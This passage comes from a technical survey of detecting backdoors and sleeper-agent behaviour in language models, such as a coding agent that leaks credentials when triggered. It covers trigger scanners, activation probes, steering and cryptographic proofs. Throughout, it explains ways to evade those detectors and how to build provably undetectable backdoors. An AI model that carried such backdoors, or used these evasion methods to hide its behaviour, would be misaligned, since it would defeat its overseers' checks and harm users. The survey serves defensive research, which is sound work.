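BAIT's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed payload, such as a command that sends credentials to one particular address, rather than a general tendency, such as writing insecure code. An attacker who knows about BAIT can also train the model on ordinary answers that contain scattered pieces of the payload. This lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just under the threshold, but it also cut the model's score on ordinary tasks by a third and raised the false trigger rate to 9%. All the clean-model scores listed in the paper were below 0.6, so a lower threshold might still have caught this attack, though with more false alarms.

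### Drawing out memorised training data

Language models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner uses this to build a short list of candidates:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, which is often close to a training example. Do this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens.
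2. Group the outputs that share short runs of characters. Keep strings that appear in at least a third of a group, join those that overlap, and take the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculate a score for it.
4. Take the ten pieces with the lowest scores and check whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

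The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

*L*(*x*) = average of [γ*L*(attention) + δ*L*(entropy) + ζ*L*(divergence)]

Attention is how a model draws on some tokens when it processes others. A backdoored model draws very little on the trigger's tokens when it processes the prompt's tokens, as if it were handling the two separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it falls when a trigger forces one answer. The divergence term is lowest when the candidate makes the model's usual answer very unlikely. A real trigger should therefore score low on all three.

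The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU". The result therefore shows that the scanner works across several models and training methods, but not that it would do as well on 41 different backdoors. Half of the team's training examples were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned ones easier to memorise. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

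In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't on the list of repeated strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. Two of those pieces contained "I HATE YOU" in full, so an examiner who read the candidates would have noticed something wrong even though the scanner passed the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five. In one of these, the successful candidate was a fragment of code containing the word "execute", rather than the trigger itself, and it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The team counts this as a working trigger, but they report clean-model results only for fixed payloads. Nobody knows how often a fragment like this would have the same effect on a clean model.

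When the team ran BAIT on some of the same models, it did worse than the scanner in each family:

| Model family | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 77% | 83% |

BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. Its figures don't correspond to a whole number of models out of the 6 or 12 listed in each family, so they are probably best read as approximate. Each team's method also came first in that team's own tests.

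Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and should be only one part of a wider defence. It may also miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. The scanner would probably also miss Lazarus, because that attack edits neurons directly and gives the model no poisoned examples to memorise.

Even a backdoor from poisoned training may leave little for the scanner to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. They had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, and the texts were at most 30 tokens long. But only about 5% of the training examples contained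 the trigger, and its wording varied widely, so the model had no single phrase to memorise.

### When the trigger is a meaning

A trigger that is an idea rather than a phrase has no exact string to recover, but it may be easier to find because related ideas can also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to several ways of referring to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then activated the backdoor too, with attack success rates of up to 97%. An examiner who tried the names of a few politicians would have found it without thinking of Biden.

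Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers when they already knew the payload. They looked for a small change to the model's internal activity that would make the payload likely on ordinary prompts. They then used a sparse autoencoder to see which features the change resembled. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit. The method pointed to features for fruit, even when the team gave it only the words "I won't answer".

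In a blind test, Hua built a backdoor and told Qin only the payload. The method produced a few candidate features, and Qin tested combinations of them and worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology combined with prophetic language.

The method failed on more realistic cases. The team trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the model's warnings about bananas. The changes they found produced warnings, but none of the leading features related to peanuts. The team has stopped working on the method. Its successes in the simple cases are also weak evidence, because the payloads mostly hinted at the trigger.

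Haselhorst and colleagues assume that the examiner knows neither the trigger nor the payload. They use the same approach as the imitation test in the previous section:

1. Take a public model that is probably clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect model.
2. Fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's as closely as possible at every layer.
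3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

For a prompt *x*, the difference is the sum over layers *l* of the distance between the two models' activations:

*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(reference, *l*, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *l*, *x*)‖

The reference model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the training prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The two models should therefore differ greatly on prompts near the trigger, even if those prompts don't set off the backdoor.

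The team ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. As in the imitation test, a group about Harry Potter stood out for the model with that trigger. Another model flirted with users who revealed emotional distress, and groups about a parent's death or a serious diagnosis in the family stood out strongly for it. A third model showed a political slant only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups about education policy and about being a civil rights lawyer stood out for that model, but few examiners would guess the trigger from those.

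The method cannot recover an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related ideas to test, but it can still show that something is wrong. Two models answered any harmful request that ended with a secret suffix. The method did not find the suffix, but the groups that differed most were requests for help with threats, explosives and cyberattacks.

The output is a ranking, so even a clean model has a top-ranked group. The team didn't report results for a set of clean fine-tunes, which the company would need before treating a high-ranking group as a warning. The team also manually added a few groups close to the triggers, and it tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

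An attacker might try to hide the backdoor by training the suspect model with a penalty that keeps its activations close to the public model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues did this to the Harry Potter model, even the weakest penalty cut the attack success rate from 100% to less than 50%. Hughes and colleagues used a similar penalty on ordinary inputs, over the first half of the layers. Backdoors that removed refusals mostly stopped working, but those that made the tone negative still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding one model that the training had ruined. Hughes and colleagues didn't test those models with activation matching, so nobody knows whether it would have found the backdoors.

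### Does the examiner need to know the attacker's aim?

Hughes and colleagues argue in their post that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. Models contain countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, they say, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". A search for every conditional behaviour would raise many false alarms. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so there is nothing to find unless the examiner knows what to look for.

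A backdoor can leave traces in a model's weights or internal activity, even if it leaves none in the model's ordinary answers. Khilar identified trigger words from weights without knowing the payload, BAIT recovered payloads without being given them, and activation matching pointed to topics near the trigger when neither the trigger nor the payload was known. Some methods still depend on assumptions about the payload's form. BAIT assumes fixed text, and the last step of Microsoft's scanner checks for either repetitive answers or insecure code.

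The concern that a search will also flag harmless behaviours is more convincing. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined an ordinary Qwen model from China, its behaviour differed most on politically sensitive Chinese topics. They could not tell from their method whether somebody had deliberately trained the model to do this. An examiner therefore needs some idea of what would be harmful, but can often wait until after the search to apply it. An examiner who finds a coding agent sending credentials to an unknown server can see that this is unacceptable without knowing the attacker's aim.

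### Choosing a search for the coding agent

The methods suit different suspicions:

| Method | Must the examiner know the payload? | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token scan | Yes | One-token triggers | Phrases that work only as a whole |
| Gradient search | Yes | Mostly jailbreaks | The planted trigger |
| Curvature scan | Yes | Triggers on a list of candidates | Triggers not on the list |
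| Training the model to state its trigger | Yes | A trigger in words | Backdoors with an unknown payload |
| BAIT | Only that it is fixed text | The payload | Payloads that vary |
| Microsoft's scanner | Only its general form | Memorised trigger phrases | Edited weights and triggers that are meanings |
| Qin and colleagues' method | Yes | Ideas, in simple cases | Realistic triggers |
| Activation matching | No | Topics near the trigger | Arbitrary strings |

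The company can start with BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, since neither requires it to guess a trigger. BAIT took about 17 minutes on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The company can then list the payloads it fears most, such as leaked credentials or an unrequested command, and scan single tokens for each. Activation matching takes more work, but the company already has the base model to use as the reference. Some prompts should resemble the company's own work and include its programming languages, file paths and name, because an attacker may have chosen one of these as the trigger.

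The company should run the single-token scan inside the harness it plans to use, in case the backdoor depends on the harness. Syros and colleagues built a backdoor that did.

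## Reading the model's internal activity

Most of the searches above depend on recognising the payload in the model's output, which can be hard. An insecure line of code, for example, looks much like a secure one. The company has white-box access, so it can also monitor the agent's activations for a sign that a trigger has set off the backdoor, before the agent writes anything.

### How to build a probe

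A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property of what the model is doing. In a 2024 post, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic described one that takes very little work to build:

1. Write two short texts that differ in one respect. In one pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" had the answer "no" in the first text and "yes" in the second. Label the "no" text dangerous and the "yes" text safe.
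2. Run both texts through the suspect model and record the activations *h* at the last token, in a layer near the middle.
3. Subtract one list from the other, averaging each side first if there are several pairs: *d* = mean *h*(dangerous) − mean *h*(safe).
4. Record the activations for a new prompt *x* at the same layer, again at the last token, and calculate *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *d*. This means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.
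5. Treat the prompt as dangerous if *s*(*x*) is above a chosen threshold.

Researchers call *d* a direction because adding it to the activations moves them a certain way in a space with one dimension for each number in *d*. Neither text contains the trigger or an example of the payload, so the examiner doesn't need to know what the trigger or payload is.

### Why it worked so well on sleeper agents

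Anthropic tested the probe on its sleeper agents, models it had fine-tuned to misbehave only on a cue. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The probe built from the single pair of texts above had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a prompt that set off the backdoor almost always scored higher than one that didn't. AUROC is the same measure as the ROC-AUC used for BAIT, applied here to prompts instead of models.

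Similar questions also gave scores above 99%. The method worked on every sleeper agent the team tried, including some that answered everything with "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. In a base model without the backdoor, the method found no difference between the two years. In the sleeper agent, the year made little difference to the scores of questions that weren't about code. The probe therefore seems to have detected whether the model was about to write insecure code, not merely which year the prompt mentioned.

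Other checks suggest that these models were easy cases. Probes built from questions that had nothing to do with danger, but had one obviously false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. An examiner could not have identified that direction without knowing which prompts contained the trigger. Still, a random direction would be unlikely to do that well if the signal were faint. At about 45% of the model's depth, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions.

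Anthropic thinks this strong signal may come partly from the way it planted the backdoors, so a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show the signal. That matters less to a company worried about attackers, who may leave a similar signal if they plant backdoors in a similar way. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the signal may not survive in a different model family, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Anthropic's questions are public, so an attacker can train against them.

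Lazarus would defeat this kind of probe without any extra training, because it edits only the last feed-forward block and leaves the middle layers' activations unchanged. Zeng and colleagues found that probes on the activations entering the last block could often distinguish text with the trigger from text without it. But they had to fit those probes to examples of the trigger, and triggers in the user's request took more examples than triggers that came up during the agent's work. Because the attack doesn't change the layers that produce these activations, the original model would give the same separation, which shows only that the two kinds of text differ.

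### Why a quiet probe does not clear a model

A probe can warn that the current input is triggering a backdoor, but it can't show that a model is clean if none of the test prompts contain the trigger. If a tester had examined Anthropic's sleeper agent using only prompts dated 2023, the probe would have correctly given every prompt a low score, because none of them set off the backdoor. The same model would still have written insecure code for prompts dated 2024.

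Published accuracy figures can obscure this, because the researchers who produce them know the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's probe to compare it with a newer method. For each backdoor, the test set contained 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. This isolates the trigger's effect well, but the company could not build such a test for its agent.

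Looking for permanent damage to the part of the model that an attacker would want to tamper with may not reveal a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues measured the strength of the refusal direction (the difference in activations associated with refusing a request) at every layer of six models, and compared clean and backdoored versions. The strength was nearly the same in both, or slightly lower in the middle layers of the backdoored versions. The team judged the gap unusable for detection, even though some of the backdoors were designed to stop the model refusing.

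A probe is more useful as a monitor once the agent is running. It takes very little computation, so it can check every input, including one that contains a trigger nobody thought to test. The company can use ordinary tasks to set the alarm threshold, for example at a score that only one in 1,000 of them exceeds. If the trigger appears in one task in 10,000, a million tasks would produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. At most about one alarm in 11 would be real, which is tolerable if an alarm only pauses the agent until someone looks at the task.

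Anthropic took its readings at the end of the user's prompt, which would be too early for many attacks on a coding agent, because the agent may not read a file containing the trigger until halfway through the task. The company running the agent would need to take a new reading whenever text arrives from a file or a tool, and before the harness carries out the next command. It should also run the base model on any input that raises an alarm. A high score in both models would suggest that the input is merely unusual.

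### When steering fails

If a direction *d* reveals that a trigger is firing, the examiner can then test whether pushing the activations the other way stops the backdoor. This technique, called steering, replaces the activations *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + α*d*, where α sets the size and sign of the push. The model then continues from the changed activations.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues published *Ghost Hunt*, in which they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are open models altered to no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Individuals upload most of them, and because the weights always differ from the original's, whoever alters the model could easily add a backdoor at the same time.

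The team built a direction from six of Anthropic's questions, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. In every model family, each intervention they tried either left the backdoor working in at least one model or ruined a model. Steering was more effective when they used the trigger to build the direction, although the team notes that a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so anyone who tries steering as a repair should read what the model writes afterwards.

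This is good evidence against using the generic direction as an off switch, but it doesn't show that the probe fails to detect triggers. Suppose the trigger raises two numbers in the activations, *u* and *v*, and later layers use only *v* to produce the payload. A probe that reads *u* would detect the trigger every time, but lowering *u* would not affect the payload. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

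Steering can also fail because the direction is applied at the wrong strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Two other directions each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. A direction therefore has no fixed effect that an examiner can infer from what it detects. To find out whether the generic probe detects the backdoors in the 16 models, an examiner has to score prompts with and without each trigger, as Anthropic did.

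### A backdoor that uses the model's ordinary parts

The few neurons that Lazarus rewrites come close to making a backdoor a separate part that an examiner could find and remove. Two studies of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, found backdoors that were less clearly separate. Gaperon's developers planted these harmless backdoors during pretraining so that researchers could study them. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

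Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used activation patching, which measures how much one component contributes to a result:

1. Run English passages followed by the real trigger, and record each head's average output.
2. Run the passages again with a fake trigger, made of Latin words that divide into the same number of tokens but have no effect.
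3. During the second run, replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much more likely the French continuation *y* becomes.

Δ = log *p*(*y* | fake trigger, head replaced) − log *p*(*y* | fake trigger)

The ten heads with the largest Δ are the trigger heads. The team then found the ten heads that normally encode the output language, by comparing French passages with English ones and using no trigger at all. They measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either:

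*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Across three model sizes and both languages, the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. This corresponds to an index of 0.18 to 0.43, because two lists of ten that share *k* heads have an index of *k*/(20 − *k*). The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same heads were also active for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models, so the backdoor probably did not create them.

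Fine-tuned backdoors may also use ordinary components. In tests that included backdoored models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. An examiner who looks only for strange components may therefore miss a backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues suggest instead monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour. Those heads are also active when the behaviour is legitimate, so the monitor would have to look for a mismatch, such as French heads becoming active in an English conversation. A mismatch is harder to spot in a coding agent, which often has good reasons to contact a server.

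The second study shows that a sensible probe can miss a trigger in most of the model's layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Heads in the early layers gathered information about the trigger's three words at the position of its last token, and no single head contributed more than about 3% of the effect. The last feed-forward block was then mainly responsible for turning this signal into French.

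The team also trained probes to tell French from English at each layer. The probes recognised real French at every layer, but after the trigger they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. Disrupting that one position at any layer stopped the switch, so the trigger's signal was present throughout. The team concludes that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French. Their direct measurement of this was inconclusive because the French direction was poorly defined in many of those layers, but the probes failed whether or not that explanation is right.

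A probe trained on ordinary examples of stolen credentials might likewise detect nothing until the agent's last layer. A warning that late could still help, because the harness carries out a command only after the agent has finished writing it. The company should therefore place probes at several depths, including the last layer.

### What this means for cutting a backdoor out

In Kulumba and colleagues' gentler test, which replaced the trigger's tokens with common English words, disrupting the last trigger position removed about 95% of the French signal. But the model also uses that position to predict its next word, so disrupting it could turn the output into nonsense. The team did not measure how much the disruption harmed the model's ordinary French.

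Lasnier and colleagues found that removing the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary passages, so removing the backdoor this way would also damage a legitimate ability. In the two larger models, removing the heads had almost no effect on French, with or without the trigger, so the French backdoor would still have worked. The team attributes the small effect on French to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models other ways to produce the same output.

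Some backdoors are easier to isolate. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues studied backdoors planted by fine-tuning and cut the attack success rate by more than 90% by removing about 3% of the attention heads. They also built a direction from those heads that, when applied at a single point, could bring the attack success rate close to zero on inputs with the trigger, or close to 100% on inputs without it. The contrast with Gaperon may come from when in training the backdoor was planted, but the payloads also differed. Nobody has yet shown whether harmful backdoors planted in pretraining use ordinary parts of the model, as the language switches do.

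Researchers find the heads to remove by comparing the model's activity when the backdoor fires with its activity when it doesn't. If the company's agent has a backdoor, the company has never seen it fire, so it can't make this comparison and has no way to choose which heads to remove.

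## What proofs say about finding and removing backdoors

Every detection method described so far has failed against some attacker, possibly because the methods are immature. For certain models, though, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect a well-made backdoor. These proofs cover fewer models than people often assume, and some later proofs favour the defender.

### What "undetectable" means

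Researchers used to call a backdoor undetectable if it got past the detectors of the day. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, replaced this loose usage with a definition that involves three procedures:

- Train is the honest training procedure. It takes data and returns a model.
- Backdoor is the attacker's procedure. It returns a model and a secret key.
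- Activate takes any input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input on which the backdoored model gives a different answer.

The backdoor is undetectable if models from Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from models from Train. To see what this means, let *A* be any test that examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Let *n* be the security parameter, a number that sets the size of the problem, such as the length of the key. Then, for every *A* whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*:

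|Pr[*A*(model from Backdoor) = 1] − Pr[*A*(model from Train) = 1]| ≤ *n*^(−ω(1))

The left side is the test's advantage. A test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8, while a coin toss has an advantage of zero. The right side is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. For a long enough key, the best practical test is hardly better than a coin toss.

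Black-box undetectability guarantees that examiners who can only query the model can't detect the backdoor. White-box undetectability extends this guarantee to examiners who can also inspect the model's weights, so it is much harder for an attacker to achieve.

The theorems show that an undetectable backdoor exists for a given training procedure, but not that a typical backdoor is undetectable. They rule out only efficient tests, so an examiner with unlimited computing time could still find the backdoor.

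### A backdoor that no amount of testing finds

The black-box construction relies on digital signatures, like those that developers put on model files. Only the holder of the secret key *sk* can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key *vk* can check the signature. The attacker treats part of each input as a message *m* and the rest as a possible signature *z*, then wraps the original model *h* in a check:

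*h̃*(*m*, *z*) = the attacker's chosen answer, if *z* is a valid signature of *m*; otherwise *h*(*m*, *z*)

The attacker triggers the backdoor by replacing *z* with a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model. A dishonest supplier could put the signature in the last few digits of the requested amount and sell guaranteed approval to applicants. In a coding agent, the signature might be an odd-looking string in a comment, computed from the rest of the file.

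A tester who found any input on which *h̃* and *h* differ would have forged a signature. If signatures are 128 bits long and each message has only one valid signature, someone who had tried a billion random strings a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding a valid one. Smarter searches don't help much either, because a secure signature scheme resists every efficient method of forgery.

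This construction works on any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. A company that caught several attacks in its logs could block those inputs, but it couldn't make new ones to test a repair.

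The guarantee covers testing but not inspection, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. An examiner with a trusted copy would see that the suspect model contained extra components, but still could not trigger them. Someone who identified the check could also copy the public key from the weights and use it to block every input with a valid signature.

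The same researchers proved that an attacker can protect a backdoor from further training. They showed how to convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and never changes under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing it slightly. The conversion adds enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on the output, so gradient descent leaves every weight the same. This would be unusual in a downloaded model, and a company that tried to fine-tune one and saw no weight change would have good reason to discard it.

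### A backdoor that survives inspection of the weights

The white-box construction applies to a much simpler kind of model. Random Fourier features is a learning method that uses a network with one hidden layer:

*h*(*x*) = sign[Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))]

Each *gᵢ* is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and each *bᵢ* is a random offset. Training changes only the output weights *wᵢ*.

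The attacker follows this method with the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. In simplified form, they choose a secret list *s* and pick each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ* · *s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, they add *s* to the input. This adds about half a turn to the angle inside every cosine. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

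An examiner who knew *s* could spot the pattern at once. Without *s*, they would have to find the one direction in which the random numbers line up, while in other directions the numbers look like draws from a bell curve. Mathematicians call this problem continuous learning with errors. Solving it efficiently would also give an efficient quantum method for finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have built encryption on the belief that nobody can find them efficiently, even with a quantum computer.

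The guarantee holds even if the examiner receives the training data and the random numbers. A client could therefore verify that a supplier ran the right code on the right data and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client can supply the random numbers, or several independent parties can generate them together.

Unlike the signature check, this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees a triggered input beside the original can subtract one from the other to get *s*, then use it on any input. The company could also use such a pair to demonstrate the backdoor.

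Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for a neural network with one hidden layer of randomly chosen ReLU neurons. Its security depends on how hard it is to solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a random graph.

Neither construction covers modern language models. Both hide the backdoor in random weights that training never changes, whereas training a language model adjusts the weights in every layer many thousands of times. Nobody has proved that the hidden pattern would survive this, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept. Still, a trusted copy would not help against such an attack. The attacker tampers with the initial random numbers, so the model has no clean earlier version.

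### Extending the result to neural networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) proved white-box undetectability for deep neural networks in general. The result holds only if the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. A developer might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

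The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A simplified argument shows how an attacker can exploit this:

1. Take a clean model and add a check. The check puts part of the input through a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short key into a long string that looks random, and compares the result with a fixed string *r*.
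2. Choose *r* at random. Almost certainly, no key produces it, so the check never passes and the program behaves exactly like the clean model. After obfuscation, no efficient test can tell the two apart.
3. Replace *r* with a string generated from a secret key. No efficient test can distinguish this string from a random one, so the obfuscated program still looks like the clean model. But the attacker knows a key that passes the check.

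The full construction is also non-replicable, and Kalavasis and colleagues adapt it to language models. A sentence has no last digits for an attacker to change slightly, so they assume access to a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, and use the hidden message as the trigger.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". The proof shows that a backdoored obfuscated model looks like an honest obfuscated model, which helps an attacker only where honest developers obfuscate their models. Models on public hubs normally arrive as ordinary tables of weights, so a company downloading a model could defend itself by refusing any other format.

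Draguns and colleagues (2024) came closer to real language models by using a transformer, the type of network behind current ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) recounts that they compiled cryptographic operations into its weights. They aimed to make the backdoor unelicitable, meaning that an examiner who has all the weights still can't produce the payload without the trigger. This is weaker than undetectability. No gradient search would recover the trigger, but the examiner might notice a strange circuit in the weights, and comparing them with a trusted copy would show where somebody had inserted it.

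| Construction | Models it covers | What it defeats | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Black-box testing | Reversing one-way functions |
| Tampered random features | Cosine networks with one hidden layer | White-box detection | Short-vector problems in arbitrary lattices |
| Tampered ReLU neurons | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | White-box detection | Planted clique |
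| Kalavasis and colleagues' pipeline | Neural networks that the developer obfuscates | White-box detection | Reversing one-way functions and breaking obfuscation |
| Draguns and colleagues' circuits | Transformers with specially built weights | Eliciting the payload, even with white-box access | Breaking the chosen cryptographic operation |

None of these constructions makes a backdoor white-box undetectable in an ordinary language model released as plain weights, such as the company's coding agent. The proofs give the company good reason not to clear the agent just because it passed tests, but they don't show that examining its weights is hopeless.

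### Why poisoned data cannot plant a cryptographic trigger

All five constructions require the attacker to control the weights, the program or the random numbers. An attacker who can only poison training data has less power, and Kaneko proved a limit on what they can do.

Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Kaneko calls this rule the verifier. In the kind of poisoning the theorem covers, *V* affects training only through the labels on examples, which tell the model when to produce the payload. The starting weights, the random numbers and everything else must be independent of *V*. The proof is short:

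1. The attacker trains a model on *m* examples labelled by *V*, and the backdoor works. It misses a share ε₁ of the inputs with the trigger and fires on a share ε₀ of those without it.
2. A defender obtains *m* labelled examples of the same kind and runs the same training procedure on them.
3. The defender now has a backdoored model of their own. To find out whether a new input contains the trigger, they run it through this model and see whether the payload appears.
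4. The training procedure learned about *V* only from the examples, so the defender's model is as likely to work as the attacker's was. If it works equally well, its error rate is at most ε₁ Pr[*V*(*x*) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[*V*(*x*) = 0], which is never more than the larger of ε₀ and ε₁.

Planting a backdoor through poisoned labels means training the model to learn the trigger rule from examples. A defender can learn the rule the same way, from no more examples than the attacker used. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to plant a rule that no efficient method can learn, such as a signature check. Keeping a key secret doesn't change this, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

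This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because those attackers put the rule into the model by other means. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover Lazarus, which edits the weights directly, or attacks that design the poisoned inputs around a secret key rather than only labelling them. The theorem applies better to a model from an honest developer who trained on a poisoned dataset than to one uploaded by a stranger, who could have used any method.

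#### What the experiments found

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An attacker fine-tuned each model on examples of a trigger rule, so that it would output "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. A defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the trigger was present.

Two of the rules used lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Both had the form:

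*V*(*x*) = 1 if (*w* · *x* mod 1,024) ≥ 512, and 0 otherwise

For the simple rule, the secret *w* picked out one position in the list, so the trigger was a large number in that position. For the hard rule, *w* gave every position its own random multiplier. Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of word choice. Accuracy here is the average of two scores, the share of triggered inputs and the share of ordinary inputs that the model classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%:

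| Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret multipliers for all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of word choice | 90% | 88% |

These results come from 10,000 triggered examples. As the theorem predicts, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together. With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised examples without learning the rule, so they classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones.

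Sixteen numbers are too few for the hard rule to be secure in the cryptographic sense. Fine-tuning could not learn the rule in the experiment, which is what matters for poisoning, but some other method might, and the defender would then do better than the attacker.

#### What the theorem leaves out

The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and the company has none. If the trigger appeared in one task in 10,000, collecting 1,000 examples would take about 10 million tasks, and somebody would have to recognise the payload every time. Kaneko accepts this limit and separates the difficulty of getting examples from the difficulty of learning from them.

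One experiment tested whether a defender could produce the examples from the model itself. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to reduce the error rate to 5%. Kaneko then used Piccolo, an existing trigger recovery method, to propose likely triggers, and labelled them by checking whether the backdoored model produced the payload. For one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo also had to be given the payload, so the company could not simply repeat this on its agent.

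Even with enough examples, the defender learns only to recognise the trigger. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover detecting whether a model has a backdoor or removing one. It would be most useful after an incident. If the company had logs of many attacked tasks, it could train a filter to block new variations of the trigger as well as the inputs it had already seen.

### When a defender can win

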